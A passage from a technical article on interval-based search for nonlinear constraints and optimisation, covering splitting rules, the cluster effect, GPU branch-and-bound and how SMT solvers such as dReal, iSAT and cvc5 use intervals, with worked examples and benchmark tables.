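    else if B is small enough:
        add B to kept
    else:
        split B into B1 and B2
        add B1 and B2 to waiting
return kept
```

If the constraints describe counterexamples to a property and `kept` is empty when the search ends, the property holds on the whole initial box. A box in `kept` is undecided, because the contractors could not empty it and it is already smaller than the chosen tolerance. A solver that needs only a yes-or-no answer can stop at the first such box, as in the version Gao and colleagues analyse.

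To guarantee that the search ends, Gao and colleagues require each part of a split range to be at least a fixed fraction c of the original width. If the parts do not overlap, neither can be wider than 1 − c times the original, so repeated splitting eventually narrows every variable's range below the tolerance. Root-finding programs can also accept a box once an interval Newton test proves that it contains exactly one root. According to Xu and colleagues, most of them still need a size limit, because it is hard to prove that the test will eventually succeed.

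The order in which the solver takes boxes from the list affects memory use. Depth-first search takes the newest box, so the list holds only the untried siblings along one path. Breadth-first search takes the oldest, which spreads the search over the whole region but can leave very many boxes waiting. Xu and colleagues note that the order does not affect efficiency when the goal is to find every solution. It does matter when one or a few are enough. *B&P algorithms for continuous constraint problems* (Jermann, Revol and Solnon, 2025) describes a compromise that searches depth-first until it finds a solution, then jumps to a waiting box far from the solutions found so far.

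### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound uses the same kind of search to find a function's minimum or maximum. It also keeps an incumbent, the best value found so far at an actual point. When minimizing, the solver discards a box if its lower bound is no better than the incumbent, and stops when the lowest remaining bound is within a tolerance of the incumbent.

To maximize x(1 − x) on [0, 1], for example, a solver might first evaluate the function at x = 1/2 and get 1/4. The natural extension bounds the function by 1/4 on the piece [0, 1/4], so the solver can discard that piece. It must keep [3/8, 1/2], because the upper bound there is 5/16, which is greater than 1/4. Proving that the function stays below a given limit is simpler, because the limit is fixed and the solver does not need to find points with high values.

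When a problem has constraints, splitting alone may not be enough. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, an optimization solver for graphics processors, give the example of minimizing x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 1/2. The answer is 1/2, but if the solver bounds only the objective, any box that contains 0 has a lower bound of 0, and some box will contain 0 however finely the region is split. The solver must also use the constraint, for instance by contracting the range of x to [1/2, 1].

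### How many boxes a proof takes

The function x(1 − x) shows how the number of pieces depends on the enclosure. Divide [0, 1] into n equal pieces of width h = 1/n. On the piece [a, a + h], the natural extension gives the upper bound

(a + h)(1 − a).

The two factors always add up to 1 + h, so their product is largest on the pieces nearest the middle, where the factors are closest to each other. If n is even, those factors are 1/2 and 1/2 + h, and the largest bound is 1/4 + h/2. It falls slowly:

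| Equal pieces | Upper bound from the natural extension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/8 |
| 8 | 5/16 |

To prove that the function is at most 0.26, h/2 must be at most 0.01, which takes 50 pieces. An odd number of pieces gives a slightly larger bound, 1/4 + h/2 + h²/4, so 49 are not enough. (With outward rounding, even 50 pieces just miss the limit, and the proof takes 51.)

For the mean value form, let d be the distance from a piece's midpoint to 1/2. The function's value at the midpoint is 1/4 − d², and its derivative on the piece has absolute value at most 2d + h. The upper bound is therefore

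1/4 − d² + (2d + h)h/2 = 1/4 − d² + dh + h²/2.

If n is odd, this is largest at d = 0 and d = h, where it equals 1/4 + h²/2. If n is even, it is largest at d = h/2, where it equals 1/4 + 3h²/4. Seven pieces give about 0.2602 and eight give about 0.2617, so neither split proves the claim. Nine pieces give about 0.2562, which proves it.

In six dimensions, a grid with 50 pieces per variable has 50⁶ boxes, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, while a grid with nine pieces per variable has 9⁶, or about 530,000. At a million boxes per second, the first takes more than four hours and the second about half a second.

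The difference in the number of boxes needed by first-order and second-order enclosures grows as the limit gets closer to the true maximum. With an enclosure of convergence order one, halving the distance between the limit and the maximum requires boxes half as wide, which in six dimensions means 2⁶ = 64 times as many. With order two, the boxes need to be narrower only by a factor of √2, which means 8 times as many.

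A sum of six terms like x(1 − x), each in its own variable, doesn't need a full six-dimensional grid. A program can bound each term separately with 50 pieces, or 300 in total.

Contraction can also replace splitting. In the example, a counterexample must satisfy x(1 − x) ≥ 0.26. Since 1 − x is at most 1, x must be at least 0.26, and by symmetry it is at most 0.74. The next round raises the lower end to 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35 and lowers the upper end to about 0.65. After seven rounds the lower end exceeds the upper end, so no counterexample exists and the claim is proved without splitting.

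Contraction also has a large effect in practice. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) compares the optimization solvers BARON, Couenne and SCIP with and without their methods for shrinking boxes, on four libraries totaling 1,740 problems. All three performed much worse without these methods. On problems with only continuous variables, BARON still found nearly optimal points, but its bounds were often too weak to prove them optimal.

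### Adaptive splitting

A grid divides the whole region into boxes of equal size. Branch-and-prune splits a box only if its bound is too loose, so it can leave large boxes where the function is far from the limit. For x(1 − x) ≤ 0.26, the natural extension proves the claim on [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] without further splitting, and only the region near 1/2 needs narrow boxes.

The table compares equal pieces with the pieces left by repeated halving, without contraction, for the limit 0.26 and for a limit of 0.2501.

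| Enclosure | Limit 0.26: equal pieces | Limit 0.26: halving | Limit 0.2501: equal pieces | Limit 0.2501: halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extension | 50 | 18 | 5,000 | 232 |
| Mean value form | 9 | 8 | 71 | 14 |

Halving also evaluates the larger boxes that it later splits. Ending with 18 pieces takes 35 evaluations, and ending with 8 takes 15, more than the nine for equal pieces. But nobody knows in advance that nine equal pieces are enough, and the advantage of halving grows as the limit tightens.

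Adaptive splitting does not help if the function is close everywhere to the bound being proved. For example, x + (1 − x) always equals 1, but on a piece of width h the natural extension gives [1 − h, 1 + h]. Proving that the sum is at most 1.01 requires h ≤ 0.01 on every piece. For an input interval of length 1, this takes 100 equal pieces, or 128 if the pieces come from repeated halving.

A solver that has to enclose all solutions in small boxes needs many boxes when the solutions form a curve or a surface. For x² + y² = 1, it must keep boxes of width ε all the way around the circle, and their number grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a surface in three dimensions, the number grows as 1/ε².

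### NP-hardness

A. A. Gaganov proved in the 1980s that computing the range of a polynomial in several variables over a box is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

One way to see this is to turn a logic problem into a polynomial. Suppose we want to know whether some assignment of true and false satisfies both "x or not y or z" and "not x or y or z". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write one term for each clause:

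(1 − x)y(1 − z) + x(1 − y)(1 − z).

Each of the two terms is 1 when the corresponding clause is false and 0 when it is true, so at each corner of the box [0, 1]³ the polynomial equals the number of false clauses. It is linear in each variable separately, so its minimum over the box occurs at a corner. The minimum is 0 if some assignment satisfies both clauses and at least 1 otherwise.

The same construction works for any number of clauses with three literals each, and deciding whether such clauses can all be true together is NP-complete. Approximating the minimum with an error below 1/2 is also hard, because the result would still reveal whether the clauses can all be true. Gao and colleagues prove a related result for constraints built from functions such as addition, multiplication, exp and sine, with variables in bounded ranges. Deciding whether these constraints can all be satisfied is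 NP-complete, even if a solver may miss each one by a small tolerance.

These are worst-case results. Unless P = NP, no solver can be fast on every polynomial as the number of variables grows, however good its enclosures or splitting rules are. But a particular polynomial may still be easy, and the construction does not apply to polynomials in two or three variables because it uses one variable for each variable in the logic problem. Computing an enclosure is easy if it is allowed to be loose, because interval evaluation takes one pass through the formula.

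Practical problems are often much easier than the number of boxes in a full grid would suggest. Xu and colleagues gave IbexSolve up to 1,000 seconds for each polynomial system in their collection. It solved 92 of the 93 systems with one to three variables, 87 of the 100 with seven to ten, 15 of the 26 with 51 to 500, and none of the 11 larger ones. A grid with only two pieces per variable would have more than 10¹⁵ boxes in 51 dimensions, so the solver must have avoided splitting in most directions. However, the systems come largely from papers on solving equations, so they may be easier than typical problems of the same size.

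### The cluster effect

Near a solution or an optimum, a solver often has to process many tiny boxes that it can neither discard nor accept. This is called the cluster effect, and according to *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization*, Du and Kearfott first studied it for interval-based branch-and-bound.

In the earlier table's example with the natural extension and the limit 0.2501, 138 of the 232 pieces lie in the middle 2.4% of [0, 1]. The function is almost flat there, so its values are only slightly below the maximum, and an enclosure must be very tight to stay under the limit.

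The size of the cluster depends on convergence order. Suppose a function has its maximum at some point and falls off like r² at distance r from it. To prove that it exceeds its maximum by no more than ε, an enclosure at distance r can have an excess of about r² + ε. Within a distance of √ε from the maximum, that is at most 2ε. An enclosure of order one needs boxes about ε wide there, so filling this region takes on the order of

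(√ε/ε)ⁿ = ε^(−n/2)

boxes in n dimensions. For six variables and ε = 0.0001, this is about 10¹². An enclosure of order two can use boxes about √ε wide, so the number that fill the region does not depend on ε. Farther out, the boxes can grow in proportion to r, and each doubling of the distance adds roughly the same number. The total is then proportional to log(1/ε). In the table, tightening the margin above 1/4 by a factor of 100 raised the count for the mean value form only from 8 to 14.

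*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) gives the same growth rates, and notes that for order two the constant in front of the logarithm can be very large for badly conditioned problems. For example, −x² − 0.0001y² is so flat in y that the region within ε of the maximum is 100 times longer in y than in x, and covering it takes about 100 times as many square boxes as for −x² − y². The constant can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, so second-order enclosures do not remove the difficulty of high dimension. For order three, the paper states that the asymptotic complexity no longer depends on the conditioning.

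A solver can sometimes remove the whole cluster at once. If the Krawczyk operator proves that a box contains exactly one solution, the solver can record that solution and delete the rest of the box. To find the maximum of x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the solver can apply the interval Newton method to the derivative, 1 − 2x. The first step returns the single point 1/2, so the maximum must be at 1/2 or at an endpoint. Comparing the function's values at these three points gives a maximum of 1/4.

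Branch-and-bound solvers also use a simpler test. If the enclosure of a partial derivative excludes zero on a box in the interior of the region, the box contains no optimum of an unconstrained problem and can be discarded. This leaves only the boxes near points where the derivative is zero, including the box that contains the optimum.

### Choosing which variable to split

Splitting one variable often leads to splits in others, so a poor choice early on can multiply the work. Xu and colleagues describe three common rules:

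- Round-robin takes the variables in turn.
- The widest-first rule splits the variable with the widest range.
- The smear rule multiplies the width of each variable's range by the largest absolute value of the constraint's derivative with respect to it, and splits the variable with the largest product.

For 100x + y, with x in [0, 1] and y in [0, 10], the enclosure is [0, 110]. The widest-first rule splits y, which reduces the enclosure's width only to 105. The smear values are 100 for x and 10 for y, so the smear rule splits x and reduces the width to 60.

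With several constraints, a solver can score each variable by its largest smear value or by the sum of its smear values. Either way, multiplying one equation by 1,000 can change which variable the solver splits without changing the solutions. A relative version fixes this by dividing each smear value by the sum of the smear values for that equation. Xu and colleagues report that its inventors found it more efficient than the original.

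The smear rule can also keep splitting one variable until its range is below the tolerance if that variable's derivatives are much larger than the others', as *Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Guaranteed Global Optimization with Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) explains. The paper still recommends the rule because it is very often the most efficient. One remedy is to start with round-robin and move gradually to the smear rule as the boxes shrink. GEAR instead splits only variables whose ranges are at least a fixed fraction of the widest range.

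Contractors can also be used to choose where to split. In the earlier example x − y² = 0, the solutions for y lie in two separate pieces, so a solver can split y at the gap and get two boxes that exclude it.

Lookahead rules test several splits before choosing one. They usually choose better splits, but testing every variable once requires bounding two new boxes per variable. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (2019), by Huang, Kong, Gao and Zufferey, argues that the choice of split is critical when a solver needs only one solution, because a good split can lead directly to it instead of creating many boxes without progress. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the experiments, the rules performed very differently on larger problems, but none was consistently best.

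A program can also learn which splitting rule to use. In *Learning for Spatial Branching*, Ghaddar, Gómez-Casares and colleagues (2022) train a model to choose a rule for each polynomial optimization problem from the problem's features, including graphs of how its variables interact. Training happens beforehand, so it does not slow down the search. They report that the learned choice significantly outperforms the standard rules on several benchmark sets. In September 2025, Jermann and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning of splitting rules for general nonlinear constraints as a direction to explore.

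GEAR's splitting rule uses a score similar to a smear value, but takes the slopes from linear bounds on the objective and constraints and gives more weight to the constraints that matter most for the current bound. Adding this rule raised the number of solved problems from 410 to 421 out of 505. An earlier step, which made the bounds use the constraints, raised it from 269 to 366. Zhou and colleagues added the components one after another, so each gain depends on the components already in place, but better bounds clearly contributed more than the splitting rule did.

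### Parallel and GPU search

Boxes are easy to process in parallel because bounding one does not require the result for another. In branch-and-bound, the processors also need to share the incumbent, so that a good point found in one box can help discard others. Keeping the processors busy requires a steady supply of boxes, but a search starts with only one.

Parallel branch-and-bound dates to at least the 1990s, but most early versions gave each processor a large part of the search. Graphics processors (GPUs) work best when they apply the same operation to thousands of items at once. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) presents what its authors believe is the first implementation to use a modern GPU both to solve subproblems and to explore many of them in parallel. The framework selects variables for linear statistical models rather than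 splitting boxes of real inputs.

GEAR uses a GPU for spatial search. It represents the objective and constraints as one expression graph and computes linear bounds for a whole batch of boxes in one pass. Conventional solvers usually solve a linear program for each box, which gives tighter bounds but is harder to batch. Zhou and colleagues compared GEAR with six global solvers on 505 problems with bounded continuous variables, with a 180-second limit per problem. GEAR used a workstation's RTX 5090 graphics card, and the other solvers used all 16 threads of the workstation's processor.

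| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GEAR | 421 |
| Gurobi | 401 |
| SCIP | 364 |
| BARON | 297 |
| Xpress | 296 |
| Couenne | 282 |
| LindoGlobal | 274 |

GEAR solved 16 problems that none of the other six solvers could, all with exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. The other six together solved 22 that GEAR could not. On problems that both GEAR and the other solvers finished, GEAR took a median of 4 to 29 seconds, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 seconds for the fastest of the others. GEAR spends part of that time preparing the graph and starting the GPU.

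Massive parallelism explains only part of the result, because GEAR solved 293 of the 421 problems it solved in total without splitting the initial box. The other 128 needed a median of 318 boxes, and only five needed 100,000 or more. GEAR did best on problems with few constraints, solving 322 of the 330 that had at most 20 constraints. It solved none with more than 1,000 variables.

Faster hardware also helps little, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a six-dimensional grid, a machine that processes 1,000 times as many boxes in the same time allows only about 3.2 times as many pieces per variable. Neural network inputs may have hundreds of dimensions, so verifiers often split on the behaviour of individual neurons instead of the inputs.

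## How nonlinear SMT solvers use interval methods

A branch-and-prune search works on a list of constraints that must all hold. Verification problems usually also contain "or" and "not", for example because a controller switches between modes that follow different equations. Many nonlinear SMT solvers leave this logic to a SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy a purely logical formula. They use intervals only for the arithmetic.

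### From a conflict to a clause

Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 2], and the formula is

not (x < 1), and (exp(x) ≤ 2 or xy ≥ 3), and (y ≤ 1 or x + y ≤ 3).

The solver replaces each of the five inequalities with a true-or-false variable and passes the result to the SAT solver, which cannot handle exponentials or products. The SAT solver might assign false to x < 1 and true to both exp(x) ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1. The interval part then searches the box for a point with x ≥ 1, exp(x) ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1. Inverting the exponential gives x ≤ 0.70, which contradicts x ≥ 1, so no such point exists.

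Only two of the three constraints caused this conflict, so the interval part returns the clause (a list of conditions joined by "or") "x < 1 or exp(x) > 2", which the SAT solver must satisfy from then on. This clause also rules out combining exp(x) ≤ 2 with x + y ≤ 3, so the solver never tests that combination. The whole run takes three tests. The table omits negated inequalities that don't affect a test.

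| Constraints tested | Interval result | Clause returned |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 1, exp(x) ≤ 2, y ≤ 1 | x ≤ 0.70, against x ≥ 1 | x < 1 or exp(x) > 2 |
| x ≥ 1, xy ≥ 3, y ≤ 1 | x ≥ 3, outside the box | xy < 3 or y > 1 |
| x ≥ 1, xy ≥ 3, x + y ≤ 3 | x = y = 1.5, where xy is only 2.25 | xy < 3 or x + y > 3 |

After the third clause, the solver has no choices left. Since x is at least 1, exp(x) ≤ 2 is impossible, so xy ≥ 3 must hold. That rules out y ≤ 1 and also x + y ≤ 3, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If the last inequality were x + y ≤ 3.5, the third test would have found solutions near x = y = 1.75 and ended the search.

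Shorter clauses exclude more combinations of constraints. If the interval part included every constraint it received in its explanation, each clause would exclude only one combination, and a formula with n two-way choices could need 2ⁿ tests. To find a shorter explanation, the interval part can record which constraints shrank the box. If it split the box, it must combine the constraints it used on each piece.

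Gao, Kong and Clarke call this design DPLL(ICP) in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*. DPLL is the classic search procedure behind SAT solvers, and ICP stands for interval constraint propagation, another name for the branch-and-prune method.

### dReal

The best-known solver of this kind is dReal, which began at Carnegie Mellon University. It reads both SMT-LIB, the format most SMT solvers share, and a shorter format of its own. Zufferey's 2016 slides, *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, show how to write the same problem in each format. The problem is to find x in [2.4, 2.6] and y in [−10, 10] with y = cos(x), which takes two ranges and one equation in the shorter format. Variables can be real, integer or Boolean. The SAT solver handles the Boolean variables, and the interval search handles the integers with a special contractor that can, for example, shrink [0.3, 2.8] to [1, 2].

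The supported functions include polynomials, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses. The underlying theory extends to every function that a program can approximate to any desired accuracy, given accurate enough inputs, as long as all variables have bounded ranges.

The dReal home page gives an example adapted from the proof of the Kepler conjecture. With x₁ in [3, 3.14] and x₂ in [−7, 5], it asks whether

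2π − 2x₁ arcsin(cos(0.797) sin(π/x₁)) ≤ 0.915 − 0.0331x₂

can hold. The solver reports "unsat" in under a second. One forward interval evaluation is enough to see why: the left side is at least 2.2 and the right side is at most 1.15. The example shows the range of functions, but it does not test the search.

The first version of dReal combined the SMT solver OpenSMT with RealPaver's interval search. Later versions took their contractors from IBEX. In dReal 4, the standard contractor for a constraint is IBEX's forward-backward procedure, and the solver repeats the contractors until they stop making progress. The dReal manual lists a command-line option that adds the linear-programming contractor and another that uses a worklist for propagation instead.

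Gao and colleagues' algorithm stops contracting and splitting a box once the enclosure of every constraint function f on it is narrower than δ, and returns the box with the answer δ-sat. For this rule to work, whenever a contractor for f = 0 leaves a non-empty box, the enclosure of f on that box must contain zero. An enclosure that contains zero and is narrower than δ contains only values less than δ from zero, so every point of the box satisfies f = 0 to within δ.

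In the manual's example, the solver looks for x, y and z in [0, 10] such that sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with δ set to 0.001. It returns a box around x ≈ 1.2474, y ≈ 8.9294 and z ≈ 0.0684, with sides of about 0.00035, 0.00069 and 0.00044. On this box, the interval for sin(x) + cos(y) − z is about 0.00088 wide, just under δ.

A small box does not guarantee a small error. If f(x) = 1000x, f still varies by 1 over a box 0.001 wide. The text of *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes the stopping test as a limit on the width of the box, but the pseudocode tests the function's enclosure, as the guarantee requires.

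### Contracting through differential equations

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) specifies how fast a quantity changes, and its solution links the starting value, the elapsed time and the final value. Gao and colleagues treat this link as one more constraint. Given ranges for any two of the three, the solver can narrow the range of the third.

The equation dx/dt = −x has the solution x₀e⁻ᵗ. Suppose the starting value x₀ lies in [1, 2], the time t in [0, 0.8] and the final value in [0.5, 0.6]. Following the equation forwards puts the final value in [0.44, 2], which doesn't narrow its range. Even a trajectory that starts at 1 stays above 0.6 until t ≈ 0.51, so the solver narrows the time range to [0.51, 0.8]. Following the equation backwards from a final value of at most 0.6, for at most 0.8 units of time, gives a starting value of at most 1.34. The solver repeats these steps until none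 of the ranges changes.

Most nonlinear ODEs have no such formula for the solution. For these, dReal cuts the time range into short steps and uses CAPD, a library for computer-assisted proofs about dynamical systems, to enclose the solution on each step. The solver can also contract a box with little computation by using only bounds on the derivative. For example, a quantity that changes at a rate between 1 and 3 grows by at most 6 in two units of time.

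Some conditions must hold at every moment, such as a tank never overflowing. They add a "for all times" quantifier to the formula, which makes it logically harder. In practice they help the search, because the solver can discard every part of a trajectory that breaks the condition.

The main use is for hybrid systems, which alternate between continuous motion and sudden jumps. Zufferey's slides describe a ball that falls from a height of 10 and reverses its velocity when it hits the ground. The question is whether it can later be at height 1, rising at a speed of at least 1. A companion program, dReach, translates such a system into a formula with a fresh copy of the variables for each stage of the motion and an "or" between the possible modes. This technique, bounded model checking, checks only a fixed number of jumps, so an "unsat" answer does not rule out the ball reaching that state after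 more jumps. According to Zufferey, adding ODEs raises the theoretical complexity of the δ-satisfiability problem from NP to PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

### Questions with "there is" and "for all"

Maximising x(1 − x) on [0, 1] means finding an x such that x(1 − x) ≥ y(1 − y) for all y in [0, 1]. Kong and colleagues turn the "for all" condition into a contractor that uses counterexamples to narrow the range of x. Suppose the contractor finds that the function's value at y = 1/4, which is 3/16, is larger than its value at some x in the current range. Every acceptable x must then satisfy x(1 − x) ≥ 3/16, and repeated contraction shrinks the range of x towards [1/4, 3/4]. The contractor then looks for another counterexample in the remaining range.

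A better counterexample removes more of the range. With y = 1/2, the same contraction shrinks the range towards the single point 1/2. dReal can therefore improve each counterexample with ordinary local optimisation before using it. By default it spends at most 100 function evaluations or 0.01 seconds on each, since the proof does not depend on the improvement.

The search for counterexamples has its own tolerance, so it could return a y that does not beat any x and therefore contracts nothing. Kong and colleagues prevent this by requiring a violation of at least ε and running the search with a tolerance δ′ smaller than ε. With ε = 0.0005 and δ′ = 0.0002, every counterexample beats some x by at least 0.0003. If the search finds none, the condition holds to within ε. For this to be accurate enough, ε must be smaller than the δ of the whole problem.

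### Version and maintenance

The current release, dReal 4.21.06.2, dates from June 2021 and was still the version on the Python package index in October 2026. The index offers prebuilt packages for Python 3.6 to 3.11 on Linux and 3.6 to 3.9 on macOS. The installation instructions cover Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 and macOS 11 to 13.

dReal 4's dependencies include a linear-programming library, a local optimiser and IBEX, but not CAPD. This suggests that the differential-equation methods did not carry over from dReal 3, the version that Zufferey presented in 2016. Anyone repeating the ODE experiments should probably start from dReal 3.

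### Intervals inside the SAT search

Splitting and contracting a box has much in common with what a SAT solver does. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, write interval search in the notation of SAT solving, where a split is a guess, a contraction is a forced consequence and an empty box is a conflict that undoes the last guess. Their example has the constraints y = x and y = x², with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2]. The search guesses that x is in [1.7, 2], finds that x² would be at least 2.89, and backtracks to [1.5, 1.7]. Two contractions then empty the remaining range. (A forward-backward contractor would not need the guess, because x² is at least 2.25 on the whole box.)

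The solver iSAT, which Fränzle, Herde, Teige, Ratschan and Schubert described in 2007, makes logical choices and interval splits in a single search. It gives each intermediate result its own variable and treats bounds such as y ≤ 1.4 like true-or-false variables, so the clauses it learns can contain both.

In the example with two disjunctions, let z stand for xy, and suppose the search tries y ≤ 1.4. Since x is at most 2, z is at most 2.8, which conflicts with z ≥ 3. The solver can then learn the clause "y > 1.4 or z < 3". The bound 1.4 is not in the original formula, but the clause applies wherever the search assumes z ≥ 3, regardless of which other inequalities it has chosen. In the dReal design, clauses contain only constraints from the formula, so a split made during one interval test does not help the next one.

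The drawback is a larger set of possible clauses. The solver can cut a range at any number, so it may keep learning clauses about slightly different bounds, and it needs a minimum width or a minimum amount of progress to stop. When the box is small and no conflict appears, iSAT reports a candidate solution. Its successor, iSAT3, creates an ordinary logical variable for each bound when the search first needs it, so it can use more of the standard SAT-solving techniques. Eggers, Fränzle and Herde had extended the iSAT approach to differential equations by 2008, before dReal handled them.

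### Adding tests and algebra

Interval arithmetic is good at showing that a box contains no solution, but proving that one exists often takes another method. For inequalities, testing a single point can be enough. raSAT, a solver for polynomial constraints, first uses interval arithmetic to check whether all points in a box satisfy the constraints or none do. If the result is inconclusive, it tests points inside the box before splitting it further. For xy ≥ 3 and x + y ≤ 3.5 on [1.5, 2]², interval evaluation is inconclusive, but at the point (1.75, 1.75), xy = 3.0625 and x + y = 3.5, so the constraints are satisfiable.

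Testing works poorly for equations because a trial point almost never satisfies one exactly. Later versions of raSAT instead look for a sign change inside the box, which proves by the intermediate value theorem that a solution exists. Systems of equations need a more general version of this argument.

SMT-RAT, from RWTH Aachen University, is a toolbox of procedures that users can arrange in the order they choose. One of these modules contracts and splits boxes. When the boxes are small enough or contraction stalls, it passes the remaining problem to an algebraic procedure, which can give an exact answer. The interval module serves as preprocessing, removing regions with little computation so that the slower algebraic procedure has less to do.

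### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Most of these solvers build on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), an algebraic procedure that George Collins published in 1975. It divides space into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the problem changes sign. Testing one sample point per cell is therefore enough to decide whether the constraints can be satisfied.

To check whether x² + y² < 1 and xy > 0.6 have a common solution, CAD first finds the values of x where the arrangement of the two boundary curves can change. The circle x² + y² = 1 begins at x = −1 and ends at x = 1, and the curve xy = 0.6 has a break at x = 0. The curves would cross where x⁴ − x² + 0.36 = 0, which has no real solution. Their vertical order therefore stays the same throughout the interval from −1 to 0, and throughout the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 1/2, the first constraint requires y to be below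 about 0.87, and the second requires y > 1.2. This one sample therefore rules out every x between 0 and 1. By symmetry, every x between −1 and 0 is ruled out too, and no other x can satisfy both constraints.

The method uses exact algebra, so it can handle x² = 2 by storing √2 as "the positive root of x² − 2". It also needs no initial box. According to Kong and colleagues, it cannot handle transcendental functions such as sine, and the computation it needs can grow doubly exponentially. Eliminating a variable can produce many new polynomials of higher degree, and the next elimination starts from those.

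Modern solvers avoid building the whole decomposition. Z3 and Yices2 assign values to variables one at a time. When an assignment fails, they compute only the cell around it and add a clause that excludes that cell. The solver cvc5 uses a related method that covers the line of possible values with excluded intervals until no values are left or a gap provides a solution. It computes these intervals from exact polynomial roots rather than with interval arithmetic.

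MetiTarski handles transcendental functions by reducing the problem to polynomials and passing these to external programs for algebraic elimination, as Gao and colleagues explain in their work on proof generation.

### Incremental linearisation

MathSAT and cvc5 also replace each product with a fresh variable and solve the resulting linear problem, which is less constrained than the original. They add facts about multiplication only when the proposed solution gives a variable a value different from the product it replaced.

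Consider again the claim that x(1 − x) stays below 0.26 on [0, 1]. If s stands for x², a counterexample needs x − s ≥ 0.26. At first s can be anything, so the linear solver may propose x = 1 and s = 0. Since 1² is not 0, the solver adds the tangent of x² at 1, which is s ≥ 2x − 1. The next proposal might be x = 0 and s = −0.26, which leads to the tangent at 0, s ≥ 0. If the third proposal is x = 1/2 and s = 0, the new tangent is s ≥ x − 1/4. This implies x − s ≤ 1/4, so no counterexample exists.

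Three tangents are enough here, whereas the natural interval extension needed 50 equal pieces, although a solver that proposed other points would need more tangents. The solver adds the same kind of linear bounds as a linear relaxation, but it places them where its last candidate solution failed, and they hold for all real x, not only on one box. For exponentials and sines, it computes tangents and chords from Taylor polynomials, with small safety margins because the exact values are usually irrational.

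Incremental linearisation often proves unsatisfiability quickly, but it has trouble confirming solutions. The linear solver returns only rational values, and no rational number satisfies x² = 2, so its values can approach √2 forever. Showing that a solution exists requires an additional argument, which the covering method in cvc5 can provide for polynomials. cvc5 also has an optional interval propagation step, but it only tightens bounds for the other methods.

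| Approach | Solvers | Functions | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with splitting | dReal, iSAT, raSAT | any with interval rules; polynomials only in raSAT | many variables, equations, claims with little margin |
| Algebraic decomposition | Z3, Yices2, cvc5, SMT-RAT | polynomials | many variables, high degree |
| Incremental linearisation | MathSAT, cvc5 | polynomials, exponentials, sines | confirming solutions |

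### The Kepler inequalities

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid stacking used for oranges. Thomas Hales's proof relies on hundreds of nonlinear inequalities. Most have about ten variables or fewer but contain many arithmetic operations and inverse trigonometric functions. In 2014, Gao and colleagues ran dReal on 916 formulas from Flyspeck, the project to formalise the proof. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes per formula, the solver returned "unsat" for 107, or about 12%. They generated and checked formal proofs for 72 of these.

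The length of a formula was a poor guide to its difficulty. One with 2,767 arithmetic operations took 0.14 seconds, while a polynomial with 36 took 1.74 seconds. The outcome for the other 809 formulas is less clear, because the paper does not separate timeouts from δ-sat answers. The inequalities are lemmas of a theorem, so a perfect solver should refute the negation of each one. But if an inequality holds by a margin smaller than δ, the solver can return δ-sat for its negation even with unlimited time.

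Hales's original programs proved all the inequalities with interval arithmetic and linear programming, so these results don't show that intervals are too weak for the problem. His programs were written for this one purpose, whereas dReal ran without special tuning.

### Several hundred differential equations

Gao and colleagues tested the ODE methods on hybrid systems with δ between 0.001 and 0.1. The table shows some of their results, measured on a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor.

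| Model | Jumps | ODEs | Variables | δ | Answer | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 3 | 20 | 44 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 43 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 31 | 160 | 352 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 8,486 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 55 | 280 | 616 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 19,990 |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 15 | 36 | 0.002 | δ-sat | 363 |
| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 72 | 168 | 0.01 | unsat | 7.75 |
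| Bouncing ball with drag | 40 | 82 | 246 | 0.01 | unsat | 0.27 |

The largest problem, with 280 equations, took about five and a half hours. It has five equations for each of 56 stages, so the solver works on a long chain of small systems rather than one system with 280 interacting quantities. This helps explain why the time grew only 2.4 times between 160 and 280 equations, whereas a search that had to split in every direction would have become impossible.

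All the runs on the heart model ended in δ-sat. The solver found one trajectory that reaches the target, and this trajectory matched a separate simulation. Proving that no trajectory reaches a target requires covering every possible trajectory, and in the experiments the solver returned "unsat" only for simpler models. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the method can find behaviour in large models, but much weaker evidence that it can rule behaviour out.

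### SMT-COMP results

SMT-COMP is the annual competition for SMT solvers. Its division for nonlinear real arithmetic without quantifiers, QF_NRA, contains only polynomial constraints. According to SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), three solvers led on 3,104 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each:

| Solver | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-alpha | 2,813 | 1,418 | 1,395 |
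| cvc5 | 2,788 | 1,360 | 1,428 |
| Yices2 | 2,693 | | |

Z3-alpha, a version of Z3 with automatically chosen strategies, won overall, but cvc5 solved the most unsatisfiable problems and Yices2 did best with a 24-second limit. In the smaller division with quantifiers, SMT-COMP's *NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) lists SMT-RAT and YicesQS as solving 93 of 99 problems each, ahead of cvc5 with 88.

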